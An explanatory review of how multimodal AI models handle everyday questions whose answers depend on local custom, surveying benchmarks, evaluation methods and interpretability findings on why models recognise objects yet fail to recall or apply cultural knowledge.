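# Why multimodal models fail on everyday questions that depend on local culture, and what object–question–culture tests reveal

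## What a culturally grounded everyday question is

A culturally grounded everyday question is about an ordinary thing, such as a gift, a dish or a piece of clothing, and the right answer depends on local custom. People can now ask an AI model such questions by photographing the thing and typing or speaking. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Japan, in which a guest at a celebration presents a ceramic plate with four koi (ornamental carp) on it. The Japanese word for four, *shi*, sounds the same as the word for death, so a Japanese person would find the gift offensive. The same plate with three koi is harmless and has no special meaning.

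Suppose the guest had photographed the plate beforehand and asked, "Is this a good present for my host?" The answer depends on how many fish there are, what that number suggests in Japan, and the host being Japanese. The question mentions none of this, and correctly naming the fish and the plate would not have helped.

### The models and the task

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors. A small projection layer then converts those vectors into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model uses both the picture and the question to write its answer. An, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this assembly of separately trained parts "late fusion" in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, and contrast it with newer designs that mix the inputs deeper inside the network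 or pass everything through one network from the start.

The inputs a model accepts matter more to someone standing in a shop with a phone. An omni model is a single model that takes speech, images and text directly. Among recent models that answer only in text, An and colleagues list Qwen3.6, Kimi K2.5 and the larger Gemma 4 as accepting text, images and video but not sound, and MiMo-V2.5 and a much smaller Gemma 4 as also accepting sound. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes the first model in its series to take audio natively. To answer a spoken question, a model that doesn't accept sound needs a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the question and the model reads the transcript.

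Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version in *VQA* and published about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions. One intended use was helping visually impaired people. They noted that many answers are only a few words long, which makes automatic marking practical. An answer about the koi plate is harder to mark because "no" would be correct, but the guest also needs the reason and probably a suggestion for another gift.

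Test builders get round this partly by restricting the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list, usually of four options, so random guessing scores 25%. In a true/false test, it judges a single statement, and guessing scores 50%. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) converts the first format into the second. It starts with a multiple-choice question written for each picture, turns the options into separate statements, and has models judge each statement on its own. An open-ended test offers no options. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test of African cultural knowledge with typed and spoken questions, includes this format because a list of options can give hints.

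Alam, Shahroor and colleagues (2025), in *EverydayMMQA*, use all of these formats in OASIS, their dataset of images with typed and spoken questions from 18 Arab countries. They intend multiple choice to test cultural knowledge, true/false to test for hallucination (asserting what the picture does not show), and open-ended questions to test practical usefulness. But what a test item measures depends at least as much on the question as on the format. For example, a multiple-choice question about what stands in the background of a photo tests visual perception rather than cultural knowledge, whatever country the photo comes from.

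Free-form answers still have to be marked, now often by another model. Alam and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to rate each open-ended answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and faithfulness. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Cultural Safety*, use GPT-4o to give yes-or-no marks on four points, including whether the answer shows awareness of the local norm and whether its advice complies with it. They also give the judge the relevant norm in writing. That seems sensible, since the judge would otherwise have to rely on its own knowledge of the custom, and the test is meant to measure whether models have that knowledge.

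### Object, question, culture

Alam and colleagues observe that people often point at an object while they ask about it. They say an assistant then has to process what the person is pointing at, the spoken question, and the contextual knowledge that a culturally appropriate reply requires. They call this the "object–question–culture triplet" and argue that earlier resources, which mostly hold text or image–text pairs, miss it. But where they describe training a model, they use "triplet" for three input types (speech, text and image) and leave out culture.

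The first meaning is the useful one, and it fits into a line of notation (a simplification which does not come from their paper):

answer = f(object, question, culture)

*Culture* is the setting that the answer must fit, and *f* stands for everything one has to know to get from the three inputs to a good answer. This notation separates whose customs apply from what those customs are, which the term "contextual knowledge" combines. Even if a model's training covered Japanese number taboos thoroughly, it will still give the guest a bad answer if nothing in the input indicates that the host is Japanese.

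A question about an object is culture-dependent if changing only the culture can change the answer. In symbols, f(object, question, c₁) ≠ f(object, question, c₂) for some cultures c₁ and c₂, where f gives the answer.

For a photograph of a plain white dress, the question "What colour is this cloth?" has the same answer in Chengdu, Tokyo and Manchester, but the answer to "May I wear this to a funeral here?" depends on local custom. White is the traditional colour of mourning in China, while Japanese mourning dress is black. People in Britain typically wear black to funerals, but they don't have to.

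If the dress is bright red instead of white, the answer no longer varies across China, Japan and the Philippines, because custom in all three is against it. Culture-dependence therefore depends on the object and the question together, and on which cultures are compared. Anyone building a test has to look for objects on which customs differ, or the test will contain many questions that sound cultural but have the same answer everywhere.

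The funeral example also shows that naming a country doesn't fully specify a culture. In Japan, it is customary for only the immediate family and very close friends to wear the black mourning kimono, while other guests wear subdued formal clothes or Western-style mourning dress. Two people in the same city can show the same kimono, ask the same question and need different answers. Customs also change over time. Black is the mourning colour in Thailand today, but historically it was white. Yerukola and colleagues note that norms depend on who does something, toward whom and in what setting. They use countries as a stand-in for cultures, which they describe as a practical starting point. Images can also omit relevant context, so they discarded a norm about the bride's family giving a tea set because a viewer can hardly tell from an image which family gave it.

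The two koi plates keep the question and the culture fixed and change the object. They form a contrastive pair, which is two test items that differ in one relevant respect and earn credit only if the model answers both correctly. This pair can catch a model that misses the number of fish, but it doesn't test whether the answer changes with the culture. A test of that would keep the four-koi plate and place the host in a country where the number has no link with death. A model that had learned the rule "four of anything is a bad present" would answer the Japanese pair correctly but needlessly warn the guest in the second country.

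Culture can also change the answer to a question that does not ask about custom. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, someone wants a housewarming gift for a colleague in Iran who likes things made of glass, and asks where to buy the items in an attached picture, which shows wine glasses. Neither the text nor the picture is unusual on its own, but Iranian law, following Islamic law, forbids drinking or possessing alcohol. A list of shops would do if the colleague lived in France, but for Iran the useful reply is a warning and another gift idea. "Answer" in the formula therefore has to mean a fitting reply, which may go beyond the literal question.

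### Questions that only show a foreign scene

Many tests of cultural understanding instead use questions whose answers don't depend on the asker's culture. The instructions to question writers for *CVQA* (2024), a multilingual VQA benchmark built from culturally specific images, allow identity questions such as "What is this" and "where is this", though they also encourage harder ones. If a photograph of a Moroccan tagine is paired with the question "What is this?", the scene is Moroccan, but the answer is "a tagine" whoever asks and wherever they are.

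*Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (2024), a benchmark on Korean culture, goes further. Each picture comes with one question about recognising what it shows and one to four that require cultural knowledge. But the benchmark covers only one culture. What Koreans do with an object is a fact about Korea whoever asks, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would answer differently for another culture. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) instead makes the culture the answer. One of its items shows a winter sport and asks in which country it is the most popular one.

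Such questions still have some value, because a model that cannot recognise a mourning kimono is unlikely to give good advice about wearing one. But a model could do well on all of them while treating every user as if they lived in the same place.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a text-only test, has the closest published match to culture-dependence. It collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages and sorts them by how the answer relates to a region. The table sets these classes beside everyday photo questions, which are illustrations and do not come from the benchmark.

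| Class in INCLUDE-2.0 | Typical exam matter | A comparable question about a photo | Does the answer change with the culture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Mathematics, physical laws | What colour is this cloth? | No |
| Region-conditional | Speed limits, voting ages | May I wear this to a funeral here? | Yes |
| Region-anchored | Major events, internationally known figures | Which famous landmark is this? | No |
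| Region-embedded | Traditional instruments, local cuisine | Which village festival is this cake for? | No |

A model sorted the questions, labeling one region-conditional if people in several regions could plausibly ask it and get different correct answers because local rules differ. This label took priority over the others. The categories are workable but not sharply separated, as two human annotators who independently sorted a sample of 100 questions agreed on 76.

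The last two rows of the table distinguish questions that are obscure from questions whose answers depend on the culture. A question about a village cake may be very hard because few sources outside the region describe it, yet still have one fixed answer. The scores suggest that obscurity lowers accuracy more. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall when questions appeared in their original language, got 86.4% of region-anchored questions right, 77.7% of region-conditional ones and 75.2% of region-embedded ones. These scores are weak evidence about the phone-and-photo case, though. The prompt told each model which country the question came from, so the model did not have to infer the culture. The region-conditional class also relies heavily on questions about laws and institutions, which governments write down, whereas much of what a funeral guest needs to know is unwritten.

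### Who gets the wrong answers, and where they arise

Alam and colleagues imagine one tourist in Morocco and another in Qatar, and warn that an assistant that misses the difference between the two settings could give irrelevant or even offensive answers. Qiu and colleagues write of "symbolic harm", such as when a model recommends a clock as a present for a baby's birthday in China, where the gift may be associated with death. Migrants probably have more at stake than tourists, since they face everyday cultural questions at work and among neighbours for years, and people forgive a visitor's mistakes more readily than a colleague's.

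Speakers of less-resourced languages can get wrong answers because of the language itself, even before knowledge of local custom matters. In *Afri-MCQA*, models scored close to zero on open-ended questions in African languages or in speech. *Multilingual and Multimodal LLMs in the Wild* (Alam, Chowdhury and Prince, 2026) cites a survey of 106 studies on multimodal learning for 75 less-resourced languages, the vast majority of which worked with text and images and neglected sound and video. These works measure the quality of answers or the coverage of research. They don't measure whether the errors harm people, though it is reasonable to infer that they do.

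Where does an answer go wrong? Qiu and colleagues take a user who uploads a photo of themselves in beachwear and asks whether it will do for sightseeing in a country with strict expectations about dress. The model has to recognise the clothing, know the local norms and apply them to this user. In that account the user has already named the country. Real users often leave it out, and some of them speak instead of typing, so the full list is longer:

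1. The model must recognise the object, down to the detail that matters, such as the number of fish on a plate.
2. It must recall how people in the place use the object and what it means to them.
3. It must work out whose customs apply, from the picture, the language or what the user has said.
4. It must judge whether the conduct in question is expected, offensive or indifferent under those customs.
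5. If the question arrives as speech, it must also understand the words, perhaps in a dialect, before any of the rest can succeed.

The answer must always match what the picture shows, even when the picture contradicts what one would expect in that place.

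## Recognising the object and recalling its local use

A model can fail a question about a local object because it does not recognise the object, or because it recognises the object but does not know what people do with it. CulturalVQA, an early test from Awal, Nayak and colleagues' *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024), includes questions of both kinds. One picture shows a woman preparing Ethiopian coffee, and the model has to name the pot she is using, a jebena. Another shows a hot drink, and recognising it as coffee is not enough, because the model has to say on which occasion a woman puts salt in it. The expected answer is "ask for blessing", which seems to refer to the Turkish custom of serving salted coffee to a suitor when his family comes to ask for the woman's hand.

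A user can help a model that fails to recognise an object by typing its name, but typing "this is Turkish coffee" does not help a model that cannot recall how the coffee is used locally. CulturalVQA's headline results gave one score per country, so a low score could mean unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar customs or both. GPT-4o scored 67% and 72% for the two North American countries and between 43% and 56% for the African ones. Those figures are now dated, and later studies have gone further in separating the two failures.

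### Why descriptions come out generic

A VLM learns what things look like from images paired with text. Such pairs are plentiful for teapots but scarce for things that people write about mainly in Serbian or Thai. Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *MELLA*, argue that this scarcity explains why answers in less-resourced languages are often fluent and accurate about what is visible but leave out what any local would notice first. For example, a model may describe a man in traditional clothing but miss that he is a well-known public figure or that a ceremony is going on. They call this "cultural hallucination", but their other term, "thin" description, fits better because the description may contain nothing false.

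They write the meaning of an image *I* as a pair:

μ(I) = (μ_den(I), μ_con(I))

Here μ_den (denotation) is what anyone can see, and μ_con (connotation) is what the thing is and means to people who share the culture. Developers often extend a model to a new language by machine-translating English captions. The model then learns to express μ_den in the new language, but it cannot learn μ_con from these translations if the English captions never contained the local name. Captions that local people wrote for their own pictures may contain that name, so Gao and colleagues collected alt-text (the short description a web author attaches to an image) from websites in eight languages and used it as training data.

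In one illustration, a user shows models a photograph of a Saudi prince and asks in Arabic for his name. One model answers "unknown". A model with better Arabic describes a man in a red and white headdress, which it calls a "qatra", apparently a garbled form of *ghutra*. Only a model with culture-specific training gives his name. The prince is a celebrity, though, and news sites name celebrities in their captions. Captions are probably less helpful for household objects, because someone posting a picture of the family coffee pot has no reason to explain to neighbours what it is for.

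A generic description is also of little use to the model itself. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four recent VLMs that write out their reasoning before answering. The questions referred to a person, place or thing only through a picture, as in "When was this tower built?" In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified what was pictured. Given the name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Multiplying the two figures suggests that a correct name would have fixed roughly two-thirds of all the errors.

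Min and colleagues then took lines of reasoning that had ended in a wrong identification and inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess. Adding another general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while adding a distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify a painted figure as Saint Peter, raised it by 13.3 points. Part of this difference comes from how they chose the clues, since they kept only those from which another model could name the entity without seeing the picture. The small gain from the general description is the more informative result. Their questions covered general knowledge rather than local custom, but the same thing plausibly happens with local objects. "A woman in an elegant black kimono" fits both the mourning kimono and the formal kimono that married female relatives wear to weddings. Only the wedding kimono has a patterned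 hem, so a longer description that omits the hem does not help distinguish them.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, tested whether models' descriptions keep such details. Five models described 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the J. Paul Getty Museum. An image generator then recreated each object from the description alone, and another model classified the generated object by culture. That model's answer matched the museum's catalogue for 52.14% of the original photographs and for 54.55% to 59.09% of the reconstructions, depending on which model had written the description. The rise is clearly larger than sampling error for only two of the five describing models, but there is no sign of an overall loss.

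The descriptions got details of the individual object wrong. One described visible yellow as gold, another described a figure as facing forward when human readers saw it from behind, and a third described stone panels with a natural pattern as ink paintings. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models preserve the type of object but lose the details of the particular one. Someone asking about a gift needs those details, because "a Japanese ceramic plate with koi" describes the type accurately but omits the number of fish, which decides whether the plate gives offence.

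The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The recogniser reported identifying the specific object in only 0.49% of the reconstructions, but it did so for just 2.67% of the original photographs, so the rate could not fall much. A more informative comparison uses the 230 objects that also had a museum-written text. Reconstructions from the museum staff's descriptions lost the recorded culture in 11.74% of cases and gained it in 10.87%. For the models' descriptions, losses ranged from 9.13% to 11.74% and gains from 10.87% to 15.22%. The models' descriptions therefore made objects look somewhat more typical than the curators' did, though the curators' texts were no better at preserving the culture. The models also received catalogue information with the photographs, so a description that names the right culture does not prove that the model recognised it by sight.

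*Polytropos* also shows a large regional gap. The recogniser placed 80.0% of the East Asian photographs correctly but only 25.0% of those from the Americas, and the gap hardly changed after reconstruction. However, the catalogue labelled 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas only as "American", and the recogniser classified one of the American pieces as European Rococo. That answer contradicts the catalogue, but it is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the object's visual features.

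### Knowing what it is and knowing what it is for

Measuring the second failure requires both kinds of question about the same picture. For *TaiwanVQA*, Hsieh, Liu and colleagues photographed food, signs, festivals and daily life in Taiwan and wrote two multiple-choice questions for each of 1,000 images. One question asks what something in the picture is, and the other requires reasoning about it. They asked each question four times, rotating the order of the options, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. Independent random guessing would earn credit for about one question in 256, instead of one in four.

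The table gives accuracy in percent. Two of its columns show subsets that matter for interpreting the gap.

| Model | Recognition, all | Recognition, no reading of text | Reasoning, all | Reasoning, answer inferable from the picture | Reasoning, outside knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4 | 91.5 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 85.1 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| InternVL3-78B | 86.5 | 82.8 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
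| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.6 | 79.3 | 62.1 | 67.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 62.7 | 63.6 | 40.3 | 45.3 | 40.3 |

Every model did better at recognition than at reasoning, and the difference for GPT-4o is nearly 20 points. Weak cultural reasoning, Hsieh and colleagues' explanation, accounts for only part of this gap, because 246 of the 1,000 reasoning questions need no knowledge of Taiwan. GPT-4o did almost exactly as badly on those as on the 674 that do, so it seems to have trouble reasoning about pictures generally. The other models in the table scored about 5 to 12 points lower on questions that needed outside knowledge than on those that did not. This difference is a better estimate of the effect of culture than the whole gap between recognition and reasoning, though the two sets of questions may also differ in other ways.

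The recognition scores need a similar correction. About a third of the recognition questions require reading Chinese text in the picture, and a model can read "beef noodles" off a shop sign without recognising the dish. Most of the models are very good at reading such text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 94.8% of these questions right, against 79.3% of the other recognition questions.

Hsieh and colleagues also removed the answer options and had GPT-4.1 compare each free answer with the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.4% to 79.5% on recognition and from 85.3% to 64.3% on reasoning, and GPT-4o fell by about 10 points on each. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar dish has no list of four possible answers, so the lower scores are closer to real use. When the pictures were withheld instead, GPT-4o still answered 30.8% of the multiple-choice reasoning questions correctly, so some of the local knowledge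 was available from the wording alone.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones very likely score higher. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) from 7 billion to 72 billion raised recognition from 74.1% to 84.6% and reasoning from 45.4% to 62.1%. Gao and colleagues claim that greater model capacity cannot make up for missing local image–text pairs. That looks too strong, unless the larger model was also trained on more pictures of Taiwan. The claim may still hold for objects that barely appear in the training data, and some places are probably covered far less than Taiwan.

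*Seeing Culture* (Satar, Ma and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, describing what an artefact means and asking the model to find it. One question asks which image goes with a Thai wedding artefact that symbolises blessings from elders or religious figures. The model first chooses among four photographs and, if it chooses correctly, must then mark where the artefact is. The test uses 1,065 images of 138 artefacts, dances and celebrations from seven Southeast Asian countries. The researchers chose crowded scenes so that other objects could distract the model.

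The choice of wrong options made a large difference to accuracy. OpenAI's o3, the best model, picked the right photograph in 91.13% of cases when the other three came from different countries, and in 73.69% when all four came from the same country. The question usually indicates the country, as in "a traditional Thai wedding", so a model can pick the only photograph that looks Thai without knowing the artefact. That doesn't work when all four look Thai. A test that draws its wrong answers from all over the world can therefore overstate a model's knowledge of local objects.

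For the second stage, Satar and colleagues score the marked region by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's region shares with the correct one divided by the total area the two cover. Two equal boxes that each half-cover the other have an IoU of one third. The mean IoU was 31.78% for o3, 16.22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.74% for GPT-4.1, although the last two chose the right photograph more than 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that models often pick the right picture without being able to point to the evidence. They may be right, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.20% on marking while choosing the right photograph in only 53.78% of cases. It is probably not better than the other three at locating the artefact, since it chose the right photograph so much less often. The second stage probably also measures, in part, how well a model can output coordinates, and the scores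 cover different questions for each model because only correct choices go forward. The stage is still useful because it can expose a correct choice based on the dancers' costumes or the temple in the background.

### The same fact in words and in a picture

If a model knows a custom in words, does it also know it from a picture? *BLEnD-Vis* provides a direct comparison, because each fact in it appears in three forms. Its authors started from 500 everyday questions in BLEnD, an earlier text-only collection, and kept those whose answers one can show in a picture. This left 313 question templates on matters such as food, sport, family and holidays, covering 16 regions. The three forms work as follows:

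- **Original:** the question names a region and asks for the thing, for example what people there typically eat on some occasion.
- **Rephrased:** the question names the thing and asks for the region.
- **Image:** the question is the rephrased one, but a picture and a phrase such as "this food" take the place of the name.

An image generator produced the 4,916 pictures, one for each pairing of an answer with a region. Each form has 21,782 multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the twelve models tested and the mean for all twelve. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

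| Model | Original | Rephrased | Image | Rephrased and image both correct | Of those correct when rephrased, share also correct with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.56 | 63.36 | 92.01 | 60.83 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.05 | 49.06 | 84.91 | 46.08 | 94 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 54.26 | 52.64 | 54.35 | 37.18 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 50.76 | 49.43 | 45.95 | 24.89 | 50 |
| Mean of twelve | 53.97 | 52.03 | 69.82 | 42.19 | 81 |

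Joint correctness, the fifth column, counts an item only if the model gives the right region both when it reads the name and when it sees the picture. It is meant to catch a model that happens to be right in one form without securely knowing the fact. Joint correctness can never exceed the lower of the two separate scores, and the mean text score was only 52.03%, so the joint mean of 42.19% is low partly because models often got the item wrong in words. On average, models that got an item right in words also got it right from the picture about four times in five, and for GPT-4o the figure was 96%. The paper takes the low joint mean as a sign that models do not connect what they read with what they see. The weaker models do show this problem, and DeepSeek-VL2-small failed on half the items it had got right in words when a picture replaced the name. When the best model was inconsistent, it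 more often recognised the region from the picture and failed when it had only the name.

Pictures raised accuracy by nearly 18 points on average compared with the rephrased text, probably because they contain more information than the name. The words "rice pudding" could describe a dish from many places, but a picture may show a local garnish, type of bowl and tablecloth, and the image generator's instructions included the region. Real photographs also contain clues to their origin. Accuracy on photographs selected by people differed by only 1.7% from accuracy on the generated pictures, so the gain is not only an effect of artificial images. A model can therefore get the image question right by working out where the scene is, without knowing anything about the pudding.

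The answer in the image form is also a region, whereas users typically want to know what people do with the object. The original text form is closer to that, and on it GPT-4o scored 69.56% and the average model 53.97%. These *BLEnD-Vis* results suggest that models often lack knowledge of the local practice, with or without a picture.

Averaged over models and forms, accuracy was 74.40% for the United States and below 48% for Assam, Algeria and North Korea. Models scored 64.92% for the United States and 49.46% for North Korea when the question named the region, but the gap widened to 77.42% and 35.48% when they had to supply the region themselves. The paper suggests that an unsure model falls back on a well-documented region. This would raise the American score as well as lower the North Korean one, so neither score is a clean measure of what the model knows.

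Further training on the rephrased text questions raised four models' average accuracy on the image questions from 70.55% to 86.70%. Training on the image questions raised accuracy on the text questions by only 3.98 points. These results may not contradict Gao and colleagues, who hold that cultural knowledge of images cannot come from language alone. The test used question templates that had not appeared in training, so the models are very unlikely to have learned the tested facts from that training. Much of the average gain came from PaliGemma2-10B, which rose from 52.67% to 92.60%, and this looks more like learning how to answer this type of question. If so, the model already had the knowledge, and the result does not show whether text can teach a model to recognise an object it has never seen.

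### Why a picture can retrieve less than a name

In *BLEnD-Vis* the pictures helped because they added clues. When a picture and a name identify the same thing and give no other clues, models usually answer better from the name. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, collected facts about landmarks, common objects and foods such as baklava and ceviche. For each model, they kept only questions about things it could identify in the picture and facts it could state when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions the model could answer from an uninformative image. On the remaining questions, the models were right 84.70% of the time when the question named the thing and 42.05% when it only showed it.

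The same gap appears with handwritten digits, so the problem is evidently not limited to culture. Models that could identify a 5 in a picture solved sums such as "5 + 17" almost perfectly, but when the question said "the digit in the image + 17", they solved only 31.28% of them. The models in this study, InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V, are old, but the study is still useful because it shows that models fail even when they recognise the object and know the fact.

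In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation of what goes wrong inside the network. They use the example of asking which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in.

1. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.
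2. When the question contains the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", MLPs in the early layers add facts associated with the glacier, including Argentina, to the vectors at the position of the name.
3. In later layers, attention picks out the fact that the question asks for and carries it to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer.
4. When the question contains a photograph instead, the vectors from the image encoder do not resemble those of any name. In the affected models, they come to represent the glacier only in the middle layers.
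5. By then the computation has passed the early MLPs that would have added Argentina. The model has recognised the glacier, but the later layers have no stored country to pick out.

Venhoff and colleagues call answering a factual question about a picture a two-hop problem, because the model must first identify the entity in the picture and then recall the fact about it. They disturbed the input and traced which parts of the network mattered for the answer. The early MLPs were important in the text-only models but not in three LLaVA models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from each layer's activations. These worked well only from the middle layers on in the LLaVA models, but throughout the network in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

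For the third piece of evidence, the researchers took the output of the early MLPs from a text-only model that had read the name and inserted it into the LLaVA model while it processed the picture. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same output at a random position. The early MLPs therefore seem to matter, but late recognition probably doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, even in these models.

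The problem also affects some models more than others. Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs that were shown a picture with their text-only counterparts, or with the same model, given the name instead. They used only pictures that the VLM had identified correctly. Eleven VLMs did worse with the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 30% to 19%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 77% to 73%. Two Gemma 3 models showed no gap, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures. The unaffected models had either learned from images and text together from the start or received very extensive image training afterwards.

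A model can also avoid the problem by writing the object's name before it answers. The name is then part of the text, and the early layers process it like any other name. When told to reason first, GPT-4o closed the gap, scoring 79% with either the picture or the name. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% with pictures, overtaking its text-only counterpart, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not benefit. Writing the name first probably explains why misidentification was the main error in the newer reasoning models that Min and colleagues studied. Such a model usually recalls the fact once it has written the right name, so most of the remaining errors come from writing the wrong one.

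The workaround requires the model to have a name for the object. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) compares the visual detail in models' internal representations with the detail they use in their answers, in tasks such as matching a point on one pictured object to the same point on another. The answers left out more of this detail for things the models could not name. A local utensil whose name the model doesn't know would therefore be hard to recognise and even harder to reason about.

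Late recognition can also affect how a model uses information it is given. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a written statement that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as the country where a building stands. Gemma-3-12B stuck to the learned fact for 2.23% of buildings when the question named the building, and for 83.04% when it showed a picture. Similarly, if an assistant looks up a note on local custom and gives it to the model, the model could ignore the note because the object appears in a photograph.

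Their explanation extends the account above. When the text names the building, attention at the position of the name picks up the contradicting statement early and dampens the MLPs that would add the learned fact. With a picture, the model recognises the building too late for this to happen. Blocking that attention made the models return to the learned fact for named buildings but changed little for pictured ones. Step-by-step reasoning did not help much. However, Gemma-3-27B hardly showed the effect, and most models showed little or none for some kinds of fact, such as birth years. Gemma-3-12B also fits the explanation poorly. It had the largest gap, yet Venhoff and colleagues found early recognition and no loss of recall in that model.

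None of this helps when the model lacks the cultural knowledge. *Beyond Words Alone* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested seeing and cultural knowledge separately by having 17 configurations of recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translate Chinese social-media posts into English. Some posts needed only the picture. In one, a word that usually means a type of camera refers to a one-handed backhand, because the photo shows tennis. Other posts needed only knowledge of internet slang, and a third group needed both. One post in the third group announces the first day of "rehab" in self-mocking slang, and only the photo shows whether the writer is taking up exercise or recovering from an injury. Adding the photo improved translations of the picture-only posts by 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 3, and of the posts that needed both by 0.197. When the researchers supplied a human-written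 description of the photo, so that the models no longer had to see anything, the posts that needed both remained harder than the picture-only posts.

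## Working out whose customs apply

A model may be able to identify a tagine and describe how Moroccans eat it, yet give bad advice because the meal is somewhere else. Whose customs apply is often clear if the user names the country, but many users don't. The model then has to rely on weaker cues, such as the language of the question, the background of the picture, the origin of the object and anything the user mentioned earlier. If the question is spoken, accent and dialect are also cues.

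These cues can point to different places. Suppose someone in Paris photographs a tagine, with the Eiffel Tower visible through the window, and asks in English, "Can I eat this with my hands?" The dish points to Morocco and the view to France, while a question in English could come from almost anywhere. If the hosts are a Moroccan family, it is normal to scoop the food with bread in the right hand. At a formal lunch with French colleagues, a fork is safer. The photograph doesn't show who the hosts are, so better image recognition would not help.

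Which cue matters also depends on the question. The answer to "Where does this dish come from?" is Morocco whatever the window shows, but the answer to "Should I leave a tip?" depends on tipping customs in Paris rather than on the dish.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, write down how a model should ideally handle an uncertain background:

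P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

Here X is the conversation, B is a possible cultural background of the user, and y is an answer. The model weights the answer that suits each background by how likely that background is. In the tagine case, B would have to be the hosts' background rather than the user's.

The formula can be used to weigh the possible answers, but not to decide when to hold back from giving one. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 60% chance that the hosts are Moroccan and a 40% chance that they are French. If the two customs differ, its best single answer will be wrong in 40% of such cases. Answering "Who is hosting?" takes the user a few seconds. Asking every time would be tiresome, and it is pointless when the answer is the same in all the likely cultures, as with the red dress at a funeral. Asking makes sense when the answers differ and a mistake would matter. The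 model can also give a conditional answer ("if your hosts are Moroccan, yes").

Whether chatbots assume a particular country depends partly on their instructions. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on legal and administrative topics, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give only one answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, responses to English prompts often compared countries or stayed general. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location or state which place its answer covers. Their prompts were bare noun phrases about law, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real users get the wrong country's customs.

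### Inferring a country without using it

Miao and colleagues tested separately whether models can infer a user's country and whether they use it when answering. Their conversations contained small clues, such as the name of a shop (Fnac for France) or the format of a phone number, and ended with a question about a picture. If the picture showed a thermometer, a French user should get the answer in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit. The researchers chose units of measurement because each country has a standard, which makes answers easy to mark. They used 3,672 conversations covering ten countries, and removed pictures that contained strong cultural signals.

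When asked directly about the user's background, the best Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models were right about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly with more clues, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's background. When told to infer the background before answering, the best models chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country, but smaller Qwen and Gemma models still lagged.

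The models' defaults came from more than one culture. Without any clues, the models mostly declined to guess the user's country. When they did guess, they most often named the United States, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 94% of the time. Yet they mostly answered in metric units, while giving prices in dollars. A model's default for table manners could therefore differ from its default for currency, and asking it to guess the user's country would not reveal either one.

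Units are easier to infer than the customs for visiting a Moroccan family in Paris, which no authority sets. A model that fails to connect "French user" with "Celsius" will therefore probably also fail to connect a user's background with unwritten customs, though the experiment did not test this.

### The language of the question

The language of a question narrows down whose customs might apply, but rarely to one country. French, for example, is an official language of 29 countries (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Location Not Found*, tested 32 models on 44 questions in 12 languages about things that vary by place, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer. Coincidence would account for only 26%, since some countries share that answer.

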